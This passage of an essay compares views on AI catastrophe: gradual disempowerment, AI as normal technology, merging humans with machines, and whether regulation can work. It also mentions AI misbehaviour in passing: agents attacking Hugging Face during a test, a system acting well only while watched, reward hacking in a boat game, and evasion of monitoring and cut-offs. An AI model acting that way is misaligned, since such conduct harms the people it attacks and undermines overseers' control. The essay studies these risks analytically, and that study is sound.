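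Culture could change in a similar way. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and circulated most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues see an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make models from other companies adopt the same persona.

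However, many people might come to dislike and resist whatever machines produce. Jedlička lists this resistance among the social forces that such scenarios leave out. Kulveit and colleagues agree that societies develop "cultural antibodies", as they did against spam, but they expect AI to change culture faster than the antibodies can form.

AI profits would replace wages as the state's main source of taxes, and machines would replace its police officers and soldiers. Even dictators have had to worry that their troops might refuse to fire on a crowd, and machines would remove that worry. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow.

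A critic could reply that somebody owns the machines, so all of this describes a few people gaining power over everyone else. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners could stop the process before they lost control themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think that competition would trap the owners too, since a general or chief executive who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind one who did not. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocracy lost power to other people, so the example doesn't show that owners as a class would lose it to their own machines. Much of the disagreement is about whether they would. If the owners kept control, the result would be an oligarchy, and the relevant laws would be those against monopoly and the abuse of state power.

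The last step concerns how institutions check one another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on those payments, and the government would no longer depend on their taxes. This attempt to fix the economy would make people rely more on democracy just as democracy was becoming weaker.

Jedlička's main criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, as of Kasirzadeh, is that they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, while real societies organise and fight over new technology. He expects a "social singularity", in which people's anticipation of very powerful AI causes upheaval before the AI arrives.

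Events in 2026 support him to some extent, because they show that people have noticed the possibility. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and members of Congress renewed their calls for a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on people failing to notice. They claim that opposition would have to produce rules that survive competition between companies and between countries, and calls for a ban are only a first step toward such rules.

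They suggest measuring how many major decisions companies leave to AI, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue and limiting the assets that AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of control.

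### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might soon become superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

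"AI as Normal Technology" first argues that AI will transform the economy slowly. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations then have to adopt the products and rearrange their work around them, which can take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit them, roughly 40 years after the first central power station opened. Regulation and the harm that errors can do slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where a tool that performs well in tests may fail on real patients.

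The second claim separates intelligence from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors of 20,000 years ago but are far more powerful, because they have better tools and institutions. AI is one of those tools, so the relevant comparison is between an AI system and people who also use AI. On this view, even a very intelligent system has only the power that people give it or that it takes from them, and engineers can limit that power in many ways. They can give a system as few permissions as possible, monitor it, and build in automatic cut-offs.

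Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the paperclip argument with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system with such poor judgement would fail in small jobs long before anyone gave it a large one. The usual reply is that a capable system might behave well in small jobs because it detects that people are watching.

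Their third claim is that governments should invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and should not try to keep AI out of dangerous hands. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, lists four kinds of measure:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and policy expertise that effective defences need
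- taking steps that would be useful however AI develops
- taking steps that assume AI remains under human control

Measures of the last kind would be of little use if that assumption proved false.

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their economics but thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. In the reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they clarify that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Their argument about misuse depends instead on the balance between attack and defence.

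"AI as Normal Technology" supports its argument with the history of computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. In biology, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

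Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They do not rule out such measures, but they want stronger justification for them. They concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that the American government has been bad at the patient work that resilience requires. The last point is a serious problem for their proposal, because people need defences before attacks come.

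### Mueller's objection to "general intelligence"

Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the concept of artificial general intelligence, on which the whole fear depends. Researchers cannot agree on whether it means matching people or surpassing them, or at which tasks. Mueller argues that they disagree because the concept is badly defined, since human intelligence is a bundle of abilities that suit particular bodies and societies. Machines already calculate far better than people, but that does not place them on a single scale that runs from insects through humans to superintelligence.

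Mueller also denies that more capable AI systems would become independent. He argues that people set a system's objective, and that when it misbehaves, the fault usually lies in what they told it to do. In his example, an AI system playing a boat-racing video game learned that it could score more by going in circles than by finishing the race. He wants regulators to deal with particular uses of AI, such as medical devices or weapons, under the laws for those fields.

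The criticism is strong against any forecast or law that assumes a system will become generally intelligent on a particular day. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*.

The criticism is much weaker against the paperclip argument, which does not need a single scale. A system would be dangerous if it were better than people at the particular things that matter for keeping control, such as hacking and planning, even if it were bad at unrelated tasks such as cooking. The boat example can support either side. Mueller is right that the fault lay in the scoring, but people who fear misaligned AI are worried about exactly this kind of fault. The harm depends on what the system can do while it pursues the wrong score.

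### What the events of 2026 support

The economic part of the normal-technology view held up fairly well, at least until the middle of the year. In their May reply, Narayanan and Kapoor cited average economic growth, American unemployment below 5%, and rising wages and employment even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June on why AI has not replaced software engineers and one from August on why AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The evidence for the August essay comes from only two case studies, by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

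But these figures do not refute gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do the last ones. Good wages in 2026 are therefore consistent with both views. This is also a weakness of the disempowerment argument, because a theory that predicts good wages until shortly before the disaster is hard to test in time. A lasting fall in labour's share of national income, or large companies letting AI systems spend money without review, would be better evidence of disempowerment.

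*AI is not normal technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

On safety, the year's events fit the normal-technology view less well. The example of the robot and the shop assumes that a system must succeed at small jobs before it can do serious damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that attackers need not wait for slow organisations, and the same is true of a system that escapes from its developer.

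Sceptics can still describe the attack as an ordinary engineering failure. Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper as saying that OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent, removed its safeguards against hacking and asked it to hack. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford says the existential danger is about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. Shipper's explanation is plausible, and better isolation might well have prevented the attack. But it is less reassuring about the future, because a leading company failed to take ordinary precautions with a system it knew was good at hacking.

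Resilience has had some successes. The security expert Bruce Schneier's *Entries Tagged "AI"* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's model Mythos to find 271 security flaws and then fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them. But Mozilla has skilled engineers and can update its browser quickly, while a small hospital may run old equipment for years. Narayanan and Kapoor say that freely available models are at most months behind the best ones, so the hospital would have very little time to protect itself before attackers had a similar model.

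Resilience also assumes that people survive the first attack and can learn from it. That assumption is reasonable for most cyberattacks, but not for an attack by a superintelligence able to defeat all resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that no system is likely to gain so much power, so the dispute is again about whether an AI could become capable enough to overpower people.

### Matching regulation to the danger

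Some measures make sense on almost any of these views. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people on both sides support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, although the two had seen no concrete federal action on these by May 2026. Their argument is also compatible with laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes, according to Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews.

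Other measures reduce one danger but increase or miss another. Allowing only a few licensed companies to run the most capable systems might prevent misuse, but it would also concentrate power and make disempowerment more likely. Laboratory tests could catch a system that seeks power, but they would miss a gradual loss of control in which every system passes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work against gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their needs.

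The table extends this reasoning to each view. Some of the entries on regulation follow from a view, but its authors did not propose them.

| Framing | What fails | How much warning | Regulation that would help | Regulation that would be useless or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive takeover | Human control of one very capable system or group of systems | Possibly none; at best, smaller incidents first | Limits and inspections before and during training, in every country able to build such a system | Damages after the event; checks only at product launch |
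| Misuse | The barriers between attackers and dangerous tools | Perhaps months between the first capable system and free copies | DNA screening, funds for defenders, delayed release | Tests of whether a system obeys its user |
| Accumulative collapse (Kasirzadeh) | Society's ability to absorb shocks | Years, but scattered across many small harms | Privacy and security rules; incident reporting across industries | A ban on superintelligence alone |
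| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | The dependence of institutions on people | Years or decades, though prosperity may hide the signs | Human control of major decisions, taxes on AI revenue, limits on AI ownership, international coordination | Safety tests of single models |
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Particular products, and institutions with weak defences | Years for economic change, much less for misuse | Audits, disclosure, rules for each industry, spending on resilience | Attempts to stop the spread of AI |
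| No general intelligence (Mueller) | Particular uses of AI | Different for each use | Existing law on medicine, weapons and other fields | Any rule that applies once a system counts as "AGI" |

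## Merging humans with machines as a way to survive

In both sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment, people and AI systems remain separate. Some people who expect superintelligence want humans to join with the machines, so that whatever ends up running the world is still partly human. People in Silicon Valley call this "the Merge". In *The Merge*, a profile of the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, Vance describes it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

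### Three kinds of merger

A brain-computer interface records signals from the brain and turns them into commands for a computer. Some interfaces also send signals to the brain, but the brain itself stays as it was. Most current implants record from the area that controls movement. The user tries to move a hand, and software learns which pattern of activity goes with each movement.

Gradual replacement would swap parts of the brain for artificial parts that do the same job, perhaps a few neurons at a time, until little biology was left. Nobody can do this yet. The closest device in common use is the cochlear implant, which does the work of damaged cells in the inner ear rather than in the brain.

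Whole brain emulation would scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it as software. In most proposals, the scan destroys the original brain. The technology is very far off. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A working model also needs more than a wiring map.

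### From Vinge to Neuralink

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed close links between people and computers among four routes to superhuman intelligence. He called this route intelligence amplification and thought it much easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He counted quite ordinary developments as steps along this route, including portable access to computer networks and chess tournaments for human-computer teams. Vinge had hoped that amplification would also be clearly safer than AI, but after reviewing his own proposals, he was sure only that they might give people more options.

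In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would link the brain to computers, and that by 2045 the artificial part of human intelligence would vastly exceed the biological part. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept the 2045 date and predicted the link for the 2030s. Kurzweil sees merger mostly as the next step in human development and only secondarily as a defence. He now advises Subsense, a startup that wants users to inhale nanoparticles that a headset would control. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reports that the headset Subsense displayed was a non-working mock-up.

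Sam Altman's 2017 blog post *The Merge* argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". His definition of a merge is very loose, ranging from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the process had already begun because phones and social media feeds direct what people do. Merger in this sense is easy to achieve but offers little protection, since someone whose phone directs their behavior is no better at competing with software. Hudson's reply, *We're not in the merge* (2017), objected that Altman assumes "the machines will want to bring us with them".

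Musk said he founded Neuralink in 2016 because a faster link between brains and computers would help people keep up with AI. People take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly through their fingers. *Elon Musk Neuralink Update*, Metacast's transcript of a talk on the company's plans, says the long-term goal is to reduce the "civilizational risk of AI", but that this will take many years and that treating brain and spinal injuries comes first.

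### The safety argument

Put as premises, the case for merger runs:

1. Superintelligence will come.
2. Humans who remain separate from it will be outcompeted.
3. A merged human would stay competitive.
4. The merged being would keep human interests.
5. Conclusion: humans should merge with machines in order to survive.

The first premise depends on whether rival companies and countries could agree to stop, which Altman doubted. The argument also works only if the merger arrives in time. Neuralink received permission for a pivotal trial, the kind on which a regulator bases its decision, about ten years after it was founded. That trial is for patients with a paralysing disease. If superintelligence is only a few years away, people would have to delay it before they could merge with it. Anyone who thinks they could delay it must reject the strong form of the first premise. Merger is therefore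 a poor substitute for regulation. Altman seems to have recognised this, because he ended his post by calling for worldwide coordination.

In arguing for the second premise, Altman assumes that an AI would want to be dominant. An aligned superintelligence would not be a rival, and people might live well beside it without implants. Merger would matter most if alignment had failed, but then people would be merging with something that did not share their goals.

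An economic version of the premise avoids this problem, because in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, people lose out even to AI systems with no goals of their own. *Humanity's Next Leap*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly says it is hard to imagine people keeping their grasp on the world without new technologies, including a closer fusion of people and machines. Narayanan and Kapoor would again compare the AI with a person who also uses AI. The premise is plausible for people who work unaided but much less certain for people with good external tools, so the case for implants depends on what an implant would add to those tools.

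### Implants in 2026

On January 28, 2024, surgeons in Phoenix opened the skull of Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016. A robot then sewed fine threads of electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. Some of the threads later pulled back from the tissue. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*, Musk put the share of working electrodes in Arbaugh's implant at 10–15%. Arbaugh could still use it to control a cursor.

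Reuters reported 21 Neuralink participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. By November 25 the company had more than 30, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The approval, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), allows Neuralink to run the trial but not to sell the device. The patients will have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) estimates that only about a hundred people worldwide have received such an implant in a trial, counting every company and university.

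These patients can benefit greatly. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who used a speech implant every day for two years without researchers present and was able to work full time.

Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million from investors including Altman and OpenAI, wants to avoid electrodes. Infobae reports that the company has not said what its product will be for. Its approach grew out of research on ultrasound, in which sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells and show where blood is flowing faster, a sign that nearby neurons are active. Ultrasound could reach many more people than surgery can. But blood flow lags neural activity by a second or so, a drawback for a company that wants a fast link.

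These devices mostly restore abilities that patients have lost, and none has made a healthy person think faster. The investment firm Contrary Research says that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for "cognitive or physical enhancement" once the technology has proved safe.

### Bits per second

Musk's argument concerns the speed of the link, which engineers measure in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. To test an implant, they usually show the user a grid of *N* squares and ask for one square after another:

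bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct choices − wrong choices) ÷ seconds.

In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 bits per second. On a grid of about 1,000 squares, where each correct choice counts for roughly 10 bits, that would be a little more than one correct choice per second. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company puts an able-bodied person using a mouse at 8–10 bits per second, so its best result is a little better than an ordinary mouse. Neuralink says the record beats most able-bodied people, but the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked that claim.

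Some Neuralink participants have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. At five characters a word, that is about 3.3 characters a second. English text carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before, so the rate is about 3.3 bits per second. The company's implants reached 11 bits per second on a different task, so a record means little unless it is compared with results from the same test.

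The table converts typing and speech in the same way. The last row assumes a language model that writes 100 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text about four characters long.

| Channel | Reported or assumed speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford trial (Popular Science) | 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second | 1.4–3.7 |
| Neuralink typing (Tesla Mag) | 40 words a minute | about 3.3 |
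| Able-bodied person with a mouse (Tesla Mag) | 8 to 10 bits per second | 8–10 |
| Very fast typist | 120 words a minute | about 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record (ETV Bharat) | 11.32 bits per second | 11.32 |
| Neuralink's target for its speech implant (Tesla Mag) | 140 words a minute | about 12 |
| One copy of a language model | 100 tokens a second | about 400 |

Human performance stays near 10 bits per second across a wide range of activities. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology collected estimates for typing, movement, perception and memory and found similar rates. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this number measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts but how hard it is pressed does not, because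 the force doesn't change the text.

If Zheng and Meister are right that people send information slowly because they decide slowly what to send, Musk has misidentified the bottleneck, and an implant that bypassed people's fingers would run into the same limit. They predicted that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, a rate he could already reach by telephone. Neuralink's results so far fit that prediction. The company plans to increase its electrodes from 1,000 to 3,000, but *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* warns that people's thinking may not speed up to match.

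The evidence is inconclusive. Neuralink's participants have been controlling cursors, a task designed for hands, and Musk predicted in October 2026 that the implant would beat the fastest speech and typing within a few years. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out control of the body, for which the brain handles far more information. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, but that figure comes from playing sounds to sheep and identifying them from the animals' brain activity. The result suggests that the hardware can carry more information, but it doesn't show that a person can produce 200 bits of decisions a second.

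Bostrom raised similar doubts in *Superintelligence* in 2014. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so the bottleneck is making sense of the data, which a cable would not help with. Surgery brings risks of infection and bleeding, while a computer outside the skull can do most of the same work and is easier to replace. People also could not simply download one another's knowledge, because each brain stores ideas in its own way. Vinge had also seen that adding a fast new channel to an adult brain would be hard, and he suggested experiments in which animals would grow up with the electrodes already in place.

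These doubts have held up well. Since 2014, hundreds of millions of people have started using AI systems through a screen, and the systems have improved without any change to their users' brains.

### Who would do the thinking

Even a faster link would not settle the third premise, because the machine part might produce nearly all the output. If a person contributes 10 of the 400 bits per second that a system produces, the person's share is 2.5%. If the system runs 1,000 copies of the model and produces 1,000 times as much, that share falls to 0.0025%.

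That calculation has limits. A model may write 400 characters a second that contain very little information. Counting every token as a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 would give about 1,700 bits per second for the same text. The share of bits a person supplies also doesn't measure their share of control. A general who answers "yes" to a plan of attack supplies one bit, and it may be the most important bit of the day. Control depends on whether the general understands the plan, and a person would understand it no faster with an implant than with a screen.

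Neuralink has already built a simple version of this arrangement. NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026) describes a prototype from October 2026 in which a participant imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running on the AI model Grok carries it out. This is very useful to somebody who cannot speak or type, but the user has the same role as anyone who gives the agent an order aloud.

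Vinge proposed chess as a small test. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played in a match between human-computer teams, and for some years a good player with a chess program could beat a program alone. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little and may make the team worse. Chess is a closed game with a clear winner, so human judgement may remain useful for longer in business or politics. Still, a merged human stays competitive only while the human part contributes something the machine lacks. After that, rivals without a human part would have the advantage.

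Supporters of merger could answer that this argument applies to slow biological brains but not to emulation. A person running as software might think a thousand times faster on better hardware, or work as a team of copies. This is the strongest form of the third premise. Emulation would also provide an advanced mind with human values that nobody had to specify. But Bostrom warned that research towards emulation might first produce an AI that uses some of the brain's methods without being a copy of any person. People would then face the alignment problem sooner, with a machine they understood poorly.

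### Whose interests would survive

Even a perfect copy of a human mind would have the interests of one particular person. Many people have wanted to rule over others, and someone merged with a machine might succeed. One of Vinge's reviewers told him that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one that had grown out of an animal's instinct for deadly competition.

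Another problem is that an interface would give the company that runs its software a direct connection to the customer's brain. Altman complained in 2017 that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms in his phone were pushing him to do. An implant that could also stimulate the brain might make this even harder. A misaligned AI connected to the implant would have a new way to influence the person who was supposed to keep it in check.

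Growth could also change what a person cares about. Vinge doubted that a mind that had expanded for thousands of years would feel much in common with its original self. Few people would refuse an education because it might alter their values, but the fourth premise has to hold for much larger changes, and its defenders have no evidence about those.

### Whether the person would survive

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers described four possible futures for humans in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He thought that people who chose integration would eventually have to leave their biological brains behind to match the machines. They would need to know whether they would survive the change.

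Emulating a person in a computer does not seem to be a way for that person to survive. If a scan left the original person unharmed and started a copy in a computer, the person in the scanner would clearly still be there, and the copy would be something like a twin. It is then hard to see why killing the original would turn the copy into that person.

A person might, however, survive uploading if the brain were replaced gradually. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After one month he behaves as before, and nearly everyone would agree that he is still Dave. If no single month ends his life, he is still alive after 100 months, when no biological brain remains. Chalmers found this argument fairly convincing and concluded that slow replacement, with the person conscious throughout, would be the safest way to upload.

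A familiar weakness of this argument is that small steps can add up to a large change even if no single step is decisive. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but taking grain after grain eventually does. Dave seems to survive if the surgeons replace 1% a month, but replacing everything within a second is almost the same as destroying him and building a copy. A supporter of gradual replacement has to explain why going slower would let him survive.

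Chalmers replies with an argument about consciousness. If Dave's experience faded as the circuits went in, he would still say that everything looked as bright as ever, and would be badly wrong about his own mind while reasoning normally. Chalmers finds that implausible. Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), is less willing to trust such reasoning. Nobody knows whether artificial circuits can support consciousness, and a circuit that copied only the behaviour would produce the same reassuring reports. She also argues that a person is not merely a pattern that can be moved from one medium to another, so anyone who merges fully with AI may die and leave a successor. She recommends caution because the philosophical question is open and a mistake would be fatal.

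Other philosophers, following Derek Parfit, think that identity matters less than people suppose, and that having a successor with one's memories and character is about as good as surviving. Under the usual definitions of existential risk, a world of flourishing successors might not be a catastrophe even if every present human had died in the process, but a world of successors that felt nothing would be. Humanity as a whole therefore has more reason to worry about consciousness than about identity, while a person deciding whether to merge with a machine has reason to worry about both.

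None of this applies to Arbaugh, who is obviously the same person with his implant as without it. But the safety argument has a problem, because an interface like his leaves the brain as slow as before, and a person might not survive the kinds of merger that might keep pace with superintelligence.

### What the law covers

Implants that merge people with machines fall under medical-device law. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to test a high-risk implant in people, and must then show that it is reasonably safe and effective for a stated use before selling it. Restoring a paralysed patient's ability to speak can justify brain surgery, but a company would find it hard to justify the same operation for a healthy person who wants to use a computer slightly faster. The FDA has less control after approval, because American doctors may generally use an approved device for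 other purposes. An implant approved for ALS could therefore reach healthy customers, although its maker could not advertise it to them.

Chile went further in 2021, becoming the first country to amend its constitution to protect the brain from technology. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Supporters call such protections "neurorights".

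The Supreme Court of Chile applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that measures electrical activity through the scalp. Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers, and he could not export them without a paid licence. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the Chilean authorities to examine the device. The case shows that a neuroright can be enforced against a foreign company, but it concerned the privacy of recordings from a consumer headset, and the court did not have to decide anything about enhancement or AI.

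In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. In it, they asked governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advised against non-medical use on children, and warned employers against using the technology to monitor staff.

These rules deal reasonably well with unsafe surgery and with companies that collect brain data without proper consent. They give some protection against an employer who requires workers to wear a headset, and Chile's guarantee of mental integrity might cover a device that manipulates its user. They help much less if nobody is ordered to merge but people who refuse can no longer find work. A regulator that approves an implant does not consider whether the AI it connects to is aligned, whether that AI would do most of the thinking,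 or whether a few enhanced people would dominate the rest. No law defines the point in a gradual replacement at which the patient who consented has ceased to exist. And if merger can mean a close friendship with a chatbot, as Altman allowed, device law and neurorights would barely apply, because such a friendship involves no surgery and no brain data.

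## The argument that regulation is futile, and whether regulators can know what to forbid

Some people look to merging with AI because they doubt that any law could stop superintelligence. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made a legal argument for that doubt in his 2010 essay "Accelerating AI". He thought it quite plausible that machines would match and then surpass human intelligence, and he cited a forecast that computer hardware would equal the human brain between 2025 and 2030.

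McGinnis was answering Bill Joy, formerly chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 had urged scientists to give up research that might lead to such machines. Joy suggested an oath like the one doctors take. McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse it because they did not share Joy's forecast. Governments would want their own scientists to break it for national defence, and private companies would pay well for the forbidden work. Even scientists who meant to keep the oath could not predict which discoveries would eventually advance AI. McGinnis thought legal prohibitions would also fail, and called them "certain to be ineffective", at least with the technology and politics of the time.

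He restated the case in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). The publisher's web page for this chapter shows only the names of the book's editors, but the table of contents of *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (DiMatteo, Poncibo and Cannarsa, 2022) lists McGinnis as the author. The essay and the chapter make four main claims:

1. Regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous, so their rules would hold back harmless work.
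2. Rival countries will not stop, and a country that stops alone gives them the advantage.
3. Nobody can verify an international ban, because AI research needs much less equipment than a nuclear bomb and can take many routes.
4. Governments would do better to subsidise safe AI.

The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank, has raised similar doubts about treaties, mass surveillance and controls on computing power. Others add a fifth claim, that law could not bind a superintelligence once one existed, but McGinnis does not rely on it.

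The 2022 chapter also says that existential risks from AI are not imminent, a premise that has since weakened. Researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and to 2042 in the December 2024 survey.

### Hirschman's three theses

In his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the economist Albert Hirschman sorted objections to reform into three kinds. As *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) summarises them, futility is the objection that a reform would do nothing to reduce the problem, perversity that it would make the problem worse, and jeopardy that it would endanger something else, such as liberty or economic growth.

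A law that requires a licence to train very large AI systems is futile if developers build just as many dangerous systems anyway, and perverse if the research moves to a country with careless laboratories. The jeopardy objection applies if the law works but delays medicines that would have saved more people than the law protects.

| Claim | Kind of objection | What its supporters have to show |
|---|---|---|
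| Regulators cannot identify dangerous research | Mostly jeopardy | Rules would block a lot of harmless work; for futility, they would also have to miss nearly all the dangerous work |
| Rivals will not stop | Mostly perversity | The rivals who take the lead would be less careful |
| Nobody can verify a ban | Futility | Cheats would build superintelligence about as soon as anyone would have without the ban |
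| Subsidies work better | A comparison, so none of the three | Money for safety lowers the risk more than rules do, and governments cannot do both |
| Law cannot bind a superintelligence | Futility | The only available rules act after the system exists |

McGinnis argues both that prohibitions would be ineffective and that the whole world would lose if the United States gave up AI. These claims are consistent only if an American ban would stop American laboratories but not foreign ones, since a ban with no effect could do no harm. In that case, regulation would change who builds advanced AI and when, and the dispute is about whether that change would be for the worse.

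Other legal critics are more concerned about the harm regulation could do. *The Folly of AI Regulation* (Yun 2024) argues that a rule can succeed against a particular harm and still leave society worse off by slowing innovation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which a new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then brittle laws that protect established companies. This is a serious objection to much technology law. But anyone who thinks extinction is at all likely would give up a great deal of innovation to prevent it, so the objection to regulating extinction risk depends on showing that the risk is small.

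Applying one of Hirschman's labels to an argument does not refute it, because some reforms are futile or perverse. He also criticised reformers for insisting that disaster will follow unless people act at once. Some of the warnings of September 2026 fit that description, and they need evidence as much as McGinnis's claims do.

### What partial success is worth

Suppose the existential risk from AI is 2% a year. The chance of getting through 20 years is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If regulation halves the yearly risk to 1%, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The calculation is crude because the real risk would change from year to year as AI systems improved.

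Even a weak rule that lowered the yearly risk from 2% to 1.9% would raise the 20-year chance of survival by about 1.4 percentage points. With more than eight billion people alive, that would save over 100 million lives on average. A rule that backfired and raised the yearly risk to 3% would cut the 20-year chance of survival from about 67% to about 54%.

A rule that cut the annual risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1% would double the average wait for one from 50 years to 100, and researchers could use the extra time to make the technology safer. People who want a permanent solution may still call the rule inadequate, because a risk of 1% a year leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a century.

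### Too early to know, too late to change

McGinnis's first claim is one half of a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, American companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the United States did not ban it for ordinary road vehicles until 1996.

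AI research illustrates the first half of the dilemma. In 2017, eight researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and tested it mainly on translation. A regulator looking for existential threats would have had no reason to stop them. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues more generally that unknowns multiply the further ahead forecasts reach, so planning around distant unknowns is impractical.

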